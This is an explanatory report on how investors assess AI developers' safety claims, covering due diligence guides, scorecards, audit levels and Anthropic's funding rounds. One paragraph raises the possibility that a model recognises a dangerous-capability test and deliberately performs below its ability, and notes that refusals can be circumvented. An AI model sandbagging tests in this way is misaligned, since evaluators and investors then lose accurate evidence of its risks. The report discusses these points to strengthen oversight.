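CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the fund manager Alphinity wrote a framework for scoring companies out of ten on how well they govern their use of AI. A company earns one point for having a director with strong technology experience and another for teaching its employees about AI. A company could score ten without showing investors any test results. For companies that need a closer look, the framework adds eight lead questions and 42 more detailed ones. One of the detailed questions is whether independent experts evaluate the company's models, particularly any foundation model (a general-purpose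 model that others can build on). This is probably the most useful question in the five guides for someone investing in a leading AI developer.

| Guide | Items counted | Whether the AI works or sells | Harm or responsible use | Law, data, security or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Ventures | 81 questions | 35 | 8 | 38 |
| Dorment and colleagues | 6 areas of focus | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Responsible Innovation Labs | 5 steps | 0 | 5 | 0 |
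| World Economic Forum | 7 questions | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| CSIRO and Alphinity | 10 indicators and 8 lead questions | 1 | 16 | 1 |

No item in the table covers whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The closest thing to a question about alignment is the coalition's advice, as Sherry reports it, that a start-up consider whether a model fits the company's values.

The main reason is probably that these guides are meant for assessing other kinds of company. UT Ventures treats OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers, and asks what a start-up that depends on their models would do if they tripled their prices. An investor could put all 81 of the firm's questions to Anthropic without learning whether its models are dangerous.

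The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published due diligence guidance for responsible AI in February 2026. The guidance applies to investors as well as AI companies, according to the law firm Freshfields, but lets each business decide which risks to prioritise.

### What investors are known to have checked

Three organisations that promote responsible investing surveyed 56 venture capital investors between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these investors, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). But only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risks as "good", and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house (ImpactAlpha, *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*). Fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence (UK Private Capital, 2026).

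Fewer than half of the surveyed investors check, and the share among all venture funds is probably lower. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) explains that the organisers sent the survey to their own networks, whose members had already shown an interest in responsible or impact investing.

Pressure from the institutions that invest in venture funds might raise the level of due diligence. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% of such institutions in an earlier survey called the harmful side effects of data and AI a significant long-term investment risk.

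Much less is public about checks on the leading developers. In late April 2026, Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to put into its next round, according to *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (Garfinkle, 2026). One market insider estimated demand at as much as $1 trillion for between $30 billion and $50 billion of shares. Clara Vydyanath, who has worked in the private-share market since 2018, told Garfinkle that she had never seen a company invite bids this way.

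The evidence doesn't show that investors checked nothing. The 48-hour deadline was for bids, and they may have made further checks before the money moved. Some of them also knew the company already. GIC and Coatue led the $30 billion round that Anthropic announced in February, and both were among the leaders of the round announced in May (Anthropic, 2026). They could have done most of their due diligence months earlier.

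General Catalyst, another investor in the February round, had signed the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments, as Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles with Federal Backing* reports, and so had promised to consider the protocol when deciding whether to invest. There seems to be no public account of whether it did, or of what any investor in either round asked about safety.

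Competition for shares probably weakens due diligence. An investor who insists on reading the full test reports before committing can lose her place to one who doesn't. However, a company with many bidders could also choose investors who care about safety and turn away those who would press it to move faster.

Thorough due diligence may not settle the decision to invest. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, interviewed people who are bringing AI tools into the industry. The tools speed up due diligence, but people still make the final decision, partly on conviction and gut feeling.

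Some buyers cannot do any due diligence. Many people who want shares in a private company buy into a special purpose vehicle, a legal entity that pools money for a single investment. One vehicle may own part of another, and Garfinkle's market insider had seen several with more than four layers. With as few as two layers, buyers may not know who holds the actual shares.

Anthropic (2026) warns that any sale of its shares without its board's approval is void, and that it will not recognise the buyer as a stockholder. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) points out that some people, and perhaps institutions, may wrongly believe they own Anthropic shares. Such buyers have no information rights against the company, so they have to judge its safety claims from public information. Some also pay very high fees. An insider described one arrangement that charged 20% upfront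 and 2% a year, or 30% over five years.

### Funds that specialise in safety

A few funds specialise in safety. ImpactAlpha names Juniper Ventures, which backs efforts to make AI secure and beneficial, and ex/ante, which invests in tools for privacy, security and reliable information. When a company sells such tools, its safety claim is about the product, so the usual check of whether the product works also tests the safety claim.

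Before investing in a start-up that sells software for detecting misbehaviour by AI agents, a fund can test the software. It can plant, say, 100 known examples of misbehaviour among thousands of normal actions, then count how many the software catches and how many false alarms it raises. This takes more technical skill than most venture funds seem to have, but it doesn't require access to a frontier developer's secrets. Juniper and ex/ante have published little about their methods, so it is unclear whether they test companies this way.

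Radical Ventures has published the method it uses for AI start-ups in general. *Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, lists possible harms in three areas: social and ethical, regulatory, and technical. The investor scores each harm for likelihood and severity. If she multiplied the two scores on five-point scales, a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) would get the same score as a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1). Morris and Rosenberg sensibly recommend using the scores to guide a discussion rather than as a checklist.

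These funds might ask a leading developer better questions than a general investor would. But a small fund would struggle to get answers in a $65 billion round, because its withdrawal would barely affect the company.

### Investors who also sell computing power

Strategic investors have plenty of access but mixed motives. Nvidia and Microsoft took part in Anthropic's February round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). The access that FTC staff described may let cloud companies see a model's problems before any other investor does.

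Cloud companies that invest in an AI developer can gain more from their sales to it than from their shares. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which agrees to buy $30 billion of computing power from it. At a 30% profit margin, the cloud company earns $9 billion on those sales. If its shares then lose half their value, it is still $4 billion ahead, while a venture fund with the same shares loses $5 billion. The cloud company therefore has less reason than the fund to reject the investment over a doubtful safety claim that might be inflating the price.

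If an accident bankrupted the developer before it bought any computing power, the cloud company would lose its $10 billion investment and the $9 billion of expected profit. It therefore has more reason than the venture fund to prevent a collapse, even though it has less reason to worry about overpaying.

A cloud company's sales to an AI company can be far larger than its investment in it. According to a headline that ran alongside The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*, Anthropic made $517 billion of computing deals in 11 months, about eight times what it raised in May. A cloud company may have invested mainly to win a customer, so other investors should be careful about treating its participation as a sign that someone well informed has approved the safety work.

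### How to question one safety claim

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. If a developer says its new model "passed" these tests, a competent investor would first ask which version the company tested. Developers keep training their models and connecting them to new tools, so a pass in March may mean little for the product customers use in June. The investor should be less confident in the claim if the company tested only an early version or can't say what has changed since.

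The investor also needs to know what counted as a pass and when the company set that threshold. If the company set it after seeing the results, it could have picked one that the model met. "Our experts were comfortable with the results" is also a bad answer, because it leaves the threshold undefined. Such vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve developers' safety policies and found commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them.

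The investor also needs to know how hard the testers tried. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that developers' policies call for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still know how, and someone may find a way around the refusal. Testers therefore need a version that doesn't refuse, good tools and many attempts. If a model completes a dangerous task on 5% of attempts, a single attempt will usually look reassuring, but 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. The investor should worry if testers used only the public version or tried each task once. She should also ask whether the model could have recognised the test and performed below its ability.

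Who did the testing also matters. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes standards for qualified teams and adequate resources, and a role for independent outside assessors. It is a bad sign if the team responsible for the launch also judged the results, or if outside assessors had only a few days with the model. It is worse if the outside assessors need the company's permission to tell investors what they found.

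The investor should ask for the results of every test, including failed and repeated tests. If the company ran ten tests and mentions eight passes, she most needs to see the other two. The company may have a good reason to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, but it could let a trusted adviser read them on its premises. If it refuses that too, she should have less confidence in its safety claims.

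An investor can also ask what would have happened if the model had failed its safety test. A good answer includes the name of the person who could have stopped the release, and preferably an example of a past release that this person delayed. If nobody at the company can say who makes that decision, a failed test might not have stopped the release.

The answers to these questions can greatly change how much a pass should reassure an investor. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous capability, and that a harmless model would pass 95% of the time. If 60% of dangerous models would also pass, a pass should lower her estimate only to about 14%, but if only 10% of them would, it should lower her estimate to less than 3%.

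Before signing, an investor can ask the company to warrant its most important answers in the contract. The company may have honest reasons to refuse some of these warranties, since even careful testers can miss things. But it should know which version it tested and whether it has shared all the results, so the investor should worry if it refuses to warrant those facts.

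## Safety ratings and outside audits

Most investors will never get to ask an AI company such questions. They can instead rely on a rating, where someone else reads the evidence and grades the company, or an audit, where an outsider inspects the company from the inside.

### What ESG ratings warn about

A rater chooses indicators to measure, gathers evidence on each one, turns the evidence into scores and decides how much each score counts towards the final grade. Every step takes judgement, so two honest raters can give the same company very different grades.

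Fund managers know from ESG ratings that raters can disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the grades that six prominent raters gave to the same 924 companies. The correlation between two raters' grades, where 1 means they move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, which estimate how likely a company is to default on its debts, it is 0.99. Default is a fairly clear event, while ESG raters have to decide what good performance means. They agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30. That is a bad sign for AI safety ratings, because many safety claims are also about governance.

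To find out why the grades differed, Berg and his co-authors sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories. Differences in scope, such as one rater counting a company's lobbying while another ignores it, explained 38% of the disagreement. Differences in how much weight raters gave each category explained 6%. Differences in how they measured the same category explained the remaining 56%. For example, two raters might both grade a company's treatment of its workers, one using staff turnover and the other using the number of workers who sue.

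The same thing could easily happen with AI. Two raters might both include outside testing, but one might check whether the company let outsiders test its model while the other counts how many days they had. A company that gave a respected tester two days would do well with the first rater and badly with the second. If raters publish their scores, an investor who disagrees with their weights can recalculate the grade in a few minutes, but one who disagrees with their measurements has to go back to the evidence.

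Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a rater who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. The pairing of rater and company explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Similarly, a rater who admires an AI company's research might score its whistleblowing policy too generously.

When raters disagree, a company can't tell which safety improvements investors will notice, and share prices are less likely to reflect any of them. Markets might therefore fail to reward safety work even if many investors wanted to. Making every rater use the same method would remove the disagreement, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate.

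### Three scorecards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the three. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it publishes the Index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. The first edition, in November 2024, graded six companies. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

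The weights given to the six areas hardly affect which company ranks first. Anthropic led in five of them, so OpenAI would come out ahead only if risk assessment, where it led, counted for nearly the whole score. The choice of indicators is more open to argument. Ten of the 37 concern information sharing, including whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could do neither and still have safe models. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven experts disagreed or check for a halo effect.

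Investors who read only a company's safety grade can miss an important change. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a score of 2.67. In July 2026 the score was 2.66, although by then Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous. The index's experts took the change seriously, and the institute's main advice to Anthropic is to reverse it. Progress in other areas may have offset the weaker promise, or the two indicators the institute had added may have affected the score.

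In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies only on the promises in their published safety policies. They took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had written down for each criterion would score 54%.

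The 54% matters because at least one company has already made each of those promises, so the others can't easily claim that nobody could make them. But a company could copy all the wording in a week without changing how it works. The researchers acknowledge that public scoring may encourage promises made mainly for show. They also cite xAI, which promised to share its test results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

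G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's policy. This did not necessarily bias the score, since people who know the criteria are likely to write a policy that meets them. But another company could raise its score the same way without becoming safer.

The third scorecard covers eight voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in 2023, including to test their models and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on them. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3%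 and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

Even the yes-or-no questions required a lot of judgement. Two researchers answered all 480 of them separately and disagreed on 117 before the team settled the final scores. Some points were also easy to earn. Four of the 30 questions cover ways of identifying AI-made images and sound, and a company that made neither could pass all four. Those four questions are worth 13.3 percentage points, as much as Apple's whole score. Eleven companies got no points for protecting model weights, but some of them may have good protection and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves.

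### How far the scorecards agree

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Written safety policies, December 2025 | White House commitments, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind (Google for the commitments) | C (2.01) | 20% | 76.7% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 66.7% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | Not scored |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 18% | 73.3% |
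| Amazon | Not graded | 18% | 66.7% |
| Nvidia | Not graded | 16% | 50.0% |
| Cohere | Not graded | 8% | 43.4% |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places on all three scorecards. For the eight companies with both a policy score and a commitments score, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.85, much higher than the average correlation between ESG ratings. This is mildly encouraging, but eight companies is a very small sample, and both scorecards may partly measure how much a company publishes.

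The raters differ most clearly over Meta and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is well ahead on the Index, but Meta is one point ahead in SaferAI's rating of their written policies. SaferAI's researchers explain that Meta described specific ways its models could lead to disaster, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index also gives credit for safety research and for tests the company has run. The two policies are so close that Google DeepMind would have come out slightly ahead if SaferAI had given the section on reducing risks twice the weight.

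The policy scores measure only written policies, so they are useful to an investor who wants to know what a company has committed to. The White House study measures what companies do, but it relies on their own descriptions. A company earned the point for a commitment if it took some action towards it, even if it also did something that worked against it. For instance, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although its use of encryption makes some abuse impossible to detect.

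The Index covers companies' written policies and practices, along with a few outcomes, such as how models score on four sets of safety tests and how companies respond to serious incidents. A newer rating concentrates on outcomes. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

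A company can't improve an outcome score by writing a better policy, but it might train its models to do well on the particular tests. Even a long test can miss rare failures, and the failures that could put a company out of business are probably rare.

### Using a grade to invest

MSCI and Sustainalytics, two of the six raters in the ESG study, could bring AI safety to the attention of many more investors, because fund managers already buy their ratings. But a good ESG rating is weak evidence that a company develops AI carefully. The two firms' main ESG ratings estimate how far environmental, social and governance problems threaten a company's own finances, so an AI system that harms strangers lowers the rating only if the harm is likely to lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. The ratings also cover the whole company. Alphabet's reflects its advertising business and data centres as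 well as the safety of Google's models.

A pension fund could instead write an AI safety grade into its mandate, the instructions it gives to the managers who invest its money. If a fund had limited its AI investments to companies with a C+ or better on the AI Safety Index, OpenAI, one of the world's largest AI companies, would have qualified in December 2025 with a score of 2.31 and dropped out in July 2026 with 2.28, because a C+ starts at 2.3. A drop of 0.03 could easily come from one expert grading more harshly that day.

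Using a grade to set a price is even harder. To use the survival formula, an investor has to know how much a company's safety work reduces its yearly chance of failure, and none of these grades is an estimate of that chance. She might guess that a C company is riskier than a C+ company, but she can't tell from the grades whether the difference is worth $50 billion or nothing.

The details behind a grade are more useful to an investor than the grade itself. SaferAI's researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, including the passages they relied on. For example, seven of the twelve policies scored zero for internal audit, so an investor in one of those companies knows to ask who on its staff checks that the safety policy is followed. The company may have a good answer that it never published.

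### What an audit could establish

Auditors could see much more than raters, who see only what a company publishes or chooses to tell them. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, and describe the access that auditors would need for each.

| Level | What the auditors can examine | How long it takes | An example of what they could conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
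| 1 | Several versions of one AI system, with some safeguards switched off, and the company's written statements | A few weeks to a few months | They found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | More of the inner workings of the main systems, internal safety records and staff in several departments | Months | The company's tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its own release rules | $1 million or more |
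| 3 | Any system, process or decision, including the full models and their training data | Several years | The company has not hidden any large training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | All of this, plus records that reveal tampering, the computer hardware and surprise inspections | Continuous | The company is keeping to an agreement, even if it has tried to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

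In a Level 1 audit, the auditors can find an obvious danger in the system they test, but they take the company's word for how it trained the model and what else it is building. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. For an investor, such an audit supports a narrow claim about one product at one time.

At Level 2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests, look for signs that it had reported only good results, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could then answer most of the questions a competent investor should ask about a dangerous-capability test, and do so better than she could herself. Level 2 audits also suit claims about process, because the auditors would compare records of past releases with what staff tell them. They could still miss a system that the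 company hid from them.

Promises and control structures are harder to audit because they are mainly about what a company will do under pressure. Level 3 auditors would follow major releases and safety exceptions as managers decided on them, so they could report whether the company had held back a model when its policy required it to. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

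An audit can also describe a product accurately and still mislead investors about the company. Besides its best-known model, a developer may run experimental versions and special versions for particular customers, and it may give its own staff tools with fewer restrictions. A company could invite auditors to inspect the product with the strongest safeguards while another of its systems posed the greatest danger. That may not matter to a customer who uses only the audited product, but a shareholder owns part of the whole company and should ask what the audit left out.

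Audit findings also go out of date as a company changes its models, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding is valid and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Investors should treat an old audit without such conditions much as they would treat old accounts.

Audit fees are tiny for the largest AI developers. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic about a millionth of its May 2026 valuation, so paying for one is a credible signal only if the company also gives the auditors deep access.

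Audits may affect insurance prices before they affect share prices. According to Brundage and colleagues, two of whom are from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, that company has proposed a standard under which businesses could get better insurance terms if they chose audited models. If insurers adopted it, the discount would give investors some idea of what an audit is worth. It would also give business customers a reason to prefer an audited developer, which could raise that developer's revenue.

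### The auditors due by December 31

Outside audits will soon become more common. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with a White House task force that each would hire an external auditor to check the safety of its models by December 31 (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Each will also set up an internal team to monitor safety. The agreement adds a deadline to promises the companies made in September in a voluntary accord, which has no penalty for being late.

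Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, but probably not enough for an auditor to start from nothing and finish even a Level 1 audit. In January, investors may therefore know who the auditors are but not what they have found. The companies also agreed to January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). So they will choose auditors before settling the standards for the controls that those auditors may have to examine.

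All six companies promised to hire an outside auditor, so having one will not help investors tell them apart. Anthropic has the highest grade on the AI Safety Index, and SpaceX owns xAI, which has an F. By January, both should be able to say that an outside auditor monitors their models. Investors will learn more from the contracts, if the companies publish them. An auditor who can examine any model and publish a critical report is far more valuable than one who sees a single product and reports privately to its managers.

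Audit findings could help investors distinguish between companies if the auditors use similar methods. If each company agrees on a different set of tests with its own auditor, investors will have the same measurement problem they have with ESG ratings. A clean report from a lenient auditor might look better than a mixed report from a strict one, which would give companies a reason to choose lenient auditors.

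### Who pays the auditor

A company normally pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after their auditors had failed to stop enormous frauds, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients. AI auditors could hardly avoid that position, because so few companies build the most capable models. An auditor with six equal-paying clients would lose a sixth of its income if one left over a harsh report, and could lose more if that report made others leave too. Auditors also depend on developers' goodwill for access, so even an unpaid auditor has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

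ESG raters mostly avoid this problem because investors pay them, as Berg and colleagues explain. The experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index are volunteers, and no company pays them. But neither investors nor volunteers can make a company open its records, and the people who see the most of an AI company tend to depend on it, which leaves them less free to criticise it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to protect the independence of auditors who are given access to a company. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop for the most lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. An official body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. From Level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

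Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. A developer then couldn't withhold an auditor's fee after a bad report. It would still control the auditors' access, so the rules would have to let them report when it had refused them access to something important.

Investors could also pay for an audit themselves before a private funding round. In a $65 billion round like Anthropic's, a $1 million audit would cost 0.0015% of the amount invested, and the investors could choose the auditor and read the full report. But they would have to agree on the audit well before competing for shares, since a Level 2 audit takes months and Anthropic's bidders had 48 hours.

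## Funding announcements, analyst reports and private valuations

Most investors buy shares in AI companies without waiting for an audit. When a funding round closes, the company usually announces the price and quotes its lead investors, and analysts sometimes publish their own valuation. These documents give some idea of what investors thought they were paying for.

### Anthropic's rounds from 2021 to 2026

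Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, before it had a product. In the announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said it planned to spend the money on making large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers advanced AI a threat to humanity, led the round.

In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn says he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn’t care". He also worried that funding a new competitor would speed up AI development. By the time of the 2023 interview, he thought his plan had failed, though he still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer he had seen.

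Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave money to AI safety research, led a $580 million funding round in April 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

This early funding is good evidence that a safety claim can attract investors, but not that markets reward safety. An investor like Tallinn might fund safety work even if it never earned him anything. Anthropic's founders could probably have raised as much from ordinary venture funds. They may have accepted a lower valuation to get investors who shared their aims, but neither announcement gives a valuation.

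Ordinary venture funds led Anthropic's next rounds. Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. In the announcement, Anthropic quoted her praise for a team "dedicated to building safe and capable AI systems".

Menlo Ventures then led a $750 million round, which The Decoder reported as secured in early 2024. The price of this round is uncertain. *Anthropic to Raise $750 Million in Menlo Ventures-Led Deal* (Heeter, Gardizy and Mascarenhas) put the company's value before the new money at $15 billion, more than three times its valuation that spring. A source told Reuters that the valuation was $18.4 billion.

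The last column of the table counts how often the words "safe" and "safety" appear in the text of each announcement.

| Date | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead investors | Run-rate revenue | "Safe" or "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Not announced | Jaan Tallinn | None | 3 |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried | None | 5 |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Not announced | Spark Capital | Not announced | 3 |
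| Early 2024 | $750 million | Reports differ | Menlo Ventures | Not announced | Not counted |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | About $1 billion in January | 0 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ | Over $5 billion | 2 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue | $14 billion | 1 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | $47 billion | 1 |

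The words appear 11 times in the first three announcements and four times in the last four, although most of the later ones are much longer. In 2022, Anthropic was raising money to study safety. By September 2025, it was presenting safety and alignment research as part of what made its models reliable enough to attract customers (Anthropic, 2025). The one mention in February 2026 came from GIC. In May 2026, Anthropic listed safety research first among the uses of the money, but none of the four investors it quoted mentioned safety (Anthropic, 2026).

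Anthropic therefore wrote less about safety in its funding announcements as its revenue grew. Investors may have become less interested in the subject, or Anthropic may have had more other news to announce with $47 billion in run-rate revenue than it did with none. It could also have been spending far more on safety research in 2026 than in 2021 while writing less about it.

Between September 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold while its run-rate revenue rose about ninefold, so the revenue multiple fell from roughly 37 to 27 and then to 20.5. Revenue growth more than accounts for the higher valuation. Investors might still have paid a safety premium in every round, but it would be hard to detect because the multiple was falling for other reasons.

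### What the investors wrote themselves

Anthropic left the word "safety" out of its March 2025 funding announcement, but its lead investor, Lightspeed, used it. Mhatre, Chahal and Duesterhoeft (2025) wrote in *Lightspeed Announces Lead Investment in Anthropic's $3.5B Series E Financing* that Anthropic's commitment to "safety, interpretability, and scalability" set it apart, and argued that businesses would not build AI into their work unless it was reliable and secure. Menlo Ventures' *Tripling Down on Anthropic* (2025), published the same day, puts safety third, after the performance and functionality of Anthropic's models. GIC (2026), when it co-led the February 2026 round, gave "a focus on safety" as one of three reasons for Anthropic's strong position, along with its links to cloud companies and the uses it had developed for its models.

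Lightspeed's *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025) makes the most complete investor case for safety. It compares Anthropic with Rubrik, a data company Lightspeed had backed that built security into its products early. After ransomware attacks, Rubrik's customers could restore their systems in minutes, while other companies faced weeks of disruption. Lightspeed concludes that customers will likewise pay "substantial premiums" for AI they can trust.

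Lightspeed's evidence from Anthropic is weaker than its analogy. Lightspeed notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached $500 million in run-rate revenue within three months, and attributes this to companies trusting it not to corrupt their code. But programmers might have bought it because it wrote better code than its rivals. Lightspeed doesn't compare Claude Code with an equally capable but less reliable product, and it owned a large stake in Anthropic when it made the argument.

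Lightspeed's other main example is a US government contract worth up to $200 million, which it credits to Claude's reliability. The government later turned away from Anthropic because the company restricted military uses of its models. Anthropic counts both reliability and refusal as part of safety, so safety may have won the company this customer before leading to the loss.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's announcements changed in a similar way. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) described the money as support for beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the companies' joint announcement that it was crucial to deploy AGI "safely and securely" (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Microsoft committed billions more in January 2023, and OpenAI (2023) promised to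 use the money for AI that was "increasingly safe, useful, and powerful". Microsoft (2023) praised OpenAI's alignment research.

OpenAI later announced three funding rounds without mentioning safety. Thrive Capital led the first, which raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, according to OpenAI's *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024). SoftBank led the second in March 2025. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) reported that it raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and Fortune (2025) called it the largest funding round of all time. A year later, SoftBank and several other investors led a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI's long announcement of that round (2026) described its customers, computing power and plans for a "superapp", and reported revenue of $2 billion a month.

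The terms of OpenAI's 2026 funding round are more informative than the announcement. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon could have made part of the money depend on an outside safety audit instead. The contract may contain unreported conditions, but the known ones reward OpenAI for moving quickly.

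Elon Musk's xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 at a valuation of $24 billion, from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. It promised AI that would be truthful and benefit humanity, but this broad aim did not commit it to any particular safety work. Its later valuation of $250 billion comes from its merger with SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

### How PitchBook valued Anthropic

Analysts have to show more of their reasoning than investors who write a few lines for an announcement. In *Anthropic*, a PitchBook note dated June 9, Rolfes (2026) examined whether the company was worth the $965 billion at which investors had just valued it. Rolfes first scored the company out of ten on five dimensions of business quality.

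| Dimension | Weight | Anthropic's score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | Large business customers who spend more each year |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | Revenue compared with the money raised |
| Governance optionality | 20% | 8.0 | The company's legal structure and who will control it |
| Moat durability | 20% | 9.0 | Coding ability and the difficulty of switching to a rival |
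| Compute independence | 15% | 8.0 | Secure access to computing power |

The weighted average is 8.2. OpenAI scored 4.8, xAI 5.0 and Safe Superintelligence, a research company with no revenue, 2.3. The highest score, 8.9, went to Databricks, which sells data software.

The five dimensions do not include safety. Safe models might help Anthropic keep its customers and so raise its revenue quality, but Rolfes explains customer loyalty mainly by how deeply businesses have built Claude into their work. The governance score covers control of the company, not the behaviour of its models. Adding safety would hardly change the ranking. If it made up a tenth of the total, Anthropic would score between 7.4 and 8.4 and OpenAI between 4.3 and 5.3, whatever safety marks they received.

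Rolfes divides each company's valuation by its quality score and finds that investors pay $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI. He concludes that the market has mispriced one of them. This doesn't follow, because a company's total value depends on its size as well as its quality. By the same measure, Databricks costs only $15.1 billion per point, mostly because it is much smaller.

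Rolfes does not use the quality scores to calculate Anthropic's value. He estimates the company's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment, and discounts it at 12% a year, which he calls the cost of equity. He assumes that the cash flow will grow by 3% a year after 2030. He finds that Anthropic would need free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030 to justify a value of $965 billion.

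A rough calculation shows where those figures come from. If Anthropic has $130 billion of free cash flow in 2030, growing at 3% a year, it will have about $134 billion in 2031. Dividing this by 9% (the 12% return minus 3% growth) gives a value of about $1.49 trillion at the end of 2030. Discounted at 12% for four years, that is worth about $946 billion today. Each extra $1 billion of free cash flow in 2030 therefore adds about $7.3 billion to today's value.

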